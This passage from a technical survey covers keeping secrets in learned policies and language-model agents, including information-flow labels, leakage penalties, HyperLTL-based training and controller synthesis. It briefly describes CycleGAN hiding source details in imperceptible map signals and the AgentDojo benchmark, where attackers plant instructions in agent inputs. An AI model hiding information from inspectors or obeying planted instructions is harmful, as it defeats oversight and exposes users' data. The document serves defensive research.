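An image translator provided an early example of training that rewards hidden information. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs to learn from. It trains a network F that turns photographs into maps and a network G that turns maps into photographs. Other networks judge whether the results look realistic. A "cyclic consistency loss" also penalizes any difference between an image and its round trip:

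‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

This loss rewards F for putting into the map whatever G needs to rebuild the photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the networks on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that G restored details that nobody could see in the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey.

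Chu and colleagues tested whether F was storing these details in a faint signal by adding noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

The requirement to "produce a realistic map" works like a permissive specification. It leaves open many small choices of shade, and after training, F's choices carried information about the source photograph. Someone who inspected the maps one at a time would have seen nothing wrong. This was not a breach of confidentiality, because F was never required to keep the photographs secret.

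In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) showed that the same incentive can lead a policy to reveal a private input. They trained a simulated assistant to connect its owner to websites through any of four mirror sites. The secret is which of four internet addresses the owner has. The mirror that corresponds to the owner's address is the fastest and earns the most reward. Ordinary training produced a policy that always chose this mirror, so anyone who saw the choice could work out the address. The measured leak was 1.38 nats per action, or about 2 bits, which is almost all the information in the address.

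### Withholding the secret

The most direct remedy is to leave the secret out of the policy's inputs. The policy is then a function of x alone, so for any given x, its actions have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. Every policy that training can produce therefore satisfies probabilistic noninterference, and the developer doesn't have to fix the visible choice in advance. In the restaurant example, this halves the best possible reward.

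Cundy and Ermon warn that withholding a secret from a policy doesn't keep it confidential if other inputs are correlated with it, as postcodes are with race. Suppose the diary assistant can't read the diary but sees a pharmacy receipt that indicates the owner's health correctly 90% of the time. The best policy follows the receipt, gets an expected reward of 0.9 and leaks about 0.53 bits, although it satisfies noninterference with respect to the diary.

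The reward can also carry the secret. Suppose an owner is ill throughout the training period. An assistant that never sees the diary tries A and earns 0, tries B and earns 1, and settles on B. The learned policy contains the bit, although the bit was never an input. To prevent this, developers have to keep private rewards out of training too, or limit what training can reveal about them, for example with differential privacy.

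Language-model agents often need private data to be useful, which makes it harder to withhold that data from them. One solution is to separate the part that chooses actions from the data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label all the data an agent handles by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Anything derived from several pieces of data inherits the restrictions on all of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the combined label on everything a model has read can soon become too restrictive.

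Costa and colleagues avoid this by storing restricted data in variables. The planner, the model that decides which tools to use, sees only a variable's name, so it can order "send the contents of variable 1 to my manager" without reading them. This works for tasks they call data-independent, where one sequence of tool calls and one final response are correct whatever the data contains. Data independence is the earlier condition on A(x, u), applied to whole sequences of actions.

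Other tasks, such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", require the planner to learn something about the data. Costa and colleagues let the planner query a separate language model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. The developer may decide to release a yes-or-no answer, although many such answers can together leak a lot of information.

Even with labels, Costa and colleagues guarantee only "explicit secrecy", which stops secret data from flowing directly into public places but doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Suppose an assistant reads the diary, then calls a tool named "recommend A" or one named "recommend B". Neither call contains text from the diary, so explicit secrecy permits both, but the choice reveals the bit. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid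 any publicly visible tool call after a tool has read something secret.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, go further by tracking how data affects which steps run. Their planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never receives the tools' outputs. Before the plan runs, a checker follows the labels through it, including its branches, and rejects it if it could send private data to the wrong place. A rejection therefore can't depend on what the tools would have returned.

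Girrens and Wang tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. No attacks succeeded, but with the label checks on, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. Most of the loss came from integrity rules, which stop untrusted data from influencing important actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much enforcing integrity reduces task completion than of how much enforcing confidentiality does.

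*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that it is also hard to decide which parts of a model's input should have separate labels, since the model may combine information from all of them. It suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each labelled input, which would bring labels closer to the third view.

### Penalizing leaks during training

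Cundy and Ermon let the policy see the secret but subtract from the reward a penalty for the mutual information between the secret and the action. In the restaurant example, we can calculate that a policy which suits the owner with probability r, whether the owner is well or ill, earns r and leaks 1 − h(r) bits, where h(r) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability r.

With a penalty of λ per bit, training maximizes r − λ(1 − h(r)), which is largest at r = 1 / (1 + 2^(−1/λ)).

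| Penalty per bit | Average reward before the penalty | Leak in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.0009 |

No finite penalty removes this leak completely. Near r = 0.5, the reward grows in proportion to r − 0.5, but the leak grows in proportion to (r − 0.5)², so a small enough leak always adds more reward than the penalty removes.

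The result is better when the agent can make the secret irrelevant. In the website task, the assistant can spend its first step buying a VPN, which gives it a reasonably good connection through every mirror. With the penalty, Cundy and Ermon's policy bought the VPN and then always used the same mirror, which reduced the leak from 1.38 to 0.0047 nats. They also compared their method with a differentially private one that adds noise during learning. At its highest noise level, that method leaked 0.11 nats and earned a total reward of 7.5, while theirs leaked 0.004 nats and earned 8.1.

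How well a penalty limits a leak depends on how accurately the leak is estimated. In another experiment, a policy had to keep a particle near the centre of a plane without revealing one of its coordinates. Cundy and Ermon estimated the leak with a second network, which used the policy's action to predict a normal distribution over the coordinate's possible values. By this measure, the leak fell to zero, but a more flexible estimate showed it rising again in later steps, when the distribution was no longer normal. A developer should therefore test the finished policy against new adversaries, not just the network used in training.

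The penalty also covers only one action at a time. Suppose an assistant makes two recommendations. It chooses the first by tossing a fair coin, then repeats it if the owner is well and switches if the owner is ill. Each recommendation is equally likely to be A or B, so neither alone reveals whether the owner is ill, but together they do. Cundy and Ermon describe stricter measures that cover whole sequences of actions.

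Opacity, a related goal in control theory, requires that an observer be unable to tell whether a secret condition holds. The traditional definition is possibilistic. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) instead train a policy to maximize the observer's remaining uncertainty while earning at least a required reward. They assume the observer knows the policy.

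Shi and colleagues show that memory can help an agent hide a secret. In their example, an agent can either wait at the start or go to one of two rooms, chosen at random, where it then stays. A sensor in each room detects it half the time at each step, and the secret is whether it ends up in the first room. An agent with memory can wait once and then go, so the sensors have only one chance to detect it. This leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. A policy without memory must use the same probability of going at every step, which leaves at most about 0.41 bits.

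Maximizing an observer's uncertainty can differ from minimizing the leak. If an agent never enters the secret room, an observer who knows its policy has no uncertainty, but the agent's movements reveal nothing new. The two goals coincide if the agent can't influence the secret, such as when it is hiding where it started. In either case, the training algorithm finds only a local optimum, so a policy that leaks less may exist.

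### Training against a formula

Hsu and colleagues' framework, HypRL, lets developers state a requirement in HyperLTL and turns it into a reward:

1. It replaces each "there is a trace" with a function that must produce a suitable trace from the traces that come before it in the formula.
2. It calculates a "robustness value", which measures how far a group of runs is from violating the formula. For two robots that must not collide, this depends on how close they get.
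3. It uses this value as the reward in a standard learning algorithm.

HypRL's experiments used planning tasks, none of which involve keeping secrets. In a wildfire simulation on a 3 × 3 grid, a medical robot had to rescue victims without entering burning areas before a firefighting robot had put out the fire. With HypRL, the rescue took 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for the same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward.

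In another test, two robots had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared ordinary training, training with a shield and training with HypRL:

| Map | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| Pentagon | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 | 75.2 | 11.9 |
| SUNY | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
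| MIT | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 23.2 |

HypRL was much faster than the shield on three maps, but on two of them the robots still collided. On those two maps, they averaged more collisions than with ordinary training, although the differences are within the margins of error. The shield prevented all collisions because it checks every step.

HypRL maximizes the probability that a sampled group of runs satisfies the formula, whereas a confidentiality policy such as observational determinism must hold for every pair of runs. An assistant that always reveals the diary bit still satisfies the formula for half of all pairs, because two runs picked at random have the same bit half the time, and then their recommendations agree. If the assistant revealed the bit only in response to one question in 10,000, almost every pair would satisfy the formula, so a high score doesn't prove that a learned policy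 is secure.

HypRL also learns a separate policy for each trace in the formula. This suits a team of robots, but noninterference compares runs of the same policy with different secrets. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák et al., 2025) introduces a logic in which several runs can share one policy and a formula can set limits on probabilities. This makes it better suited to confidentiality, but the paper proves that finding a suitable policy is undecidable in general.

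### Synthesizing a controller

Instead of rewarding a policy for satisfying a formula, a synthesis tool tries to construct a system that provably satisfies it. Whether such a tool can always succeed, or report that no solution exists, depends on the formula and on what the tool may build:

| Task | Is there a general algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Build a system of any size from a formula that uses only "there is" | Yes |
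| Build a system of any size from a formula with a single "for all" | Yes |
| Build a system of any size from a formula with two or more "for all"s | Not in general |
| Build a system up to a given size | Yes |
| Remove transitions from a given finite model | Yes |

*Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (2019) proves the result for "there is" quantifiers and shows why formulas with several "for all" quantifiers are harder. With two of them, a formula can require an output to depend only on certain inputs. Synthesis can then involve finding programs for several components at once, each seeing different information. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. *Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (2021) describes the linear fragment, a class of these formulas for which the problem is decidable.

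The last row is the controller synthesis described earlier, which Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021) proved decidable in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*. It is the most useful for policy learning because a developer often has a model of the agent's environment. The developer could remove the transitions that cause leaks, then train a policy on what remains.

This protects the secret only if the requirement is subset-closed, because training is a further refinement. Under generalized noninterference, the tool can leave all four traces of the diary assistant in place, and training can then produce the policy that reveals the bit. Under observational determinism, the tool must remove one of the restaurants. Training can then no longer cause a leak, but it can't determine the restaurant either. It can only determine choices that the friend doesn't see, such as what the assistant tells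 its owner.

### Checking again after retraining

Developers can also train a policy without restrictions and then check it by comparing its runs. This avoids rejecting a policy that sees the secret but does not reveal it. Finkbeiner's complexity results apply if the environment and the policy are finite and small enough to model, but the relational verifiers described earlier struggle even with small neural networks.

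A proof about one policy doesn't cover the policy that retraining produces, even if the guarantee is subset-closed, because the new policy refines the original specification but usually doesn't refine the old policy. If the policy keeps learning while people use it, the developer needs a new proof after every update, or a proof that covers every policy the updates could produce.

Guarantees that the surrounding software enforces are more durable than a leakage penalty, because later training without the penalty can restore the incentive to use the secret. The checks used by Costa and colleagues and by Girrens and Wang don't depend on the internals of the planner's model, so they still hold if someone retrains or replaces it. The developer has to revisit them only after changing the tools, the labels or what the planner can see.

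### Evidence that would favour each view

One way to compare the four views would be to train agents on the same tasks under each, then measure the reward the agents earn and what a new adversary can learn from their actions.

The first view would gain support if designers could fix the visible actions in advance without giving up much. This is most likely for routine tasks in which the right response to each public input is already known. The view would also gain support if attempts to hide secrets from learned policies kept failing, because fixing every visible action is safe even when the policy has access to every secret.

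The second view would gain support from tasks in which the policy has to learn which action is best but doesn't need the secret to do so. It would also help to know what share of real tasks are data-independent, and how much of a burden label checks impose when the only aim is confidentiality. Girrens and Wang's main results don't separate that burden from the burden of protecting integrity.

The third view fits tasks like the restaurant example, where the secret is useful and a small leak may be acceptable. The case for it would be stronger if policies with low estimated leaks also leaked little to adversaries that were not used in training, including ones that watch long sequences of actions.

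The fourth view needs verifiers that can check policies of realistic size faster than developers retrain them. It would be most attractive if training often produced policies that use a secret for the owner's benefit without revealing it to anyone else, since withholding the secret from them would rule such policies out.
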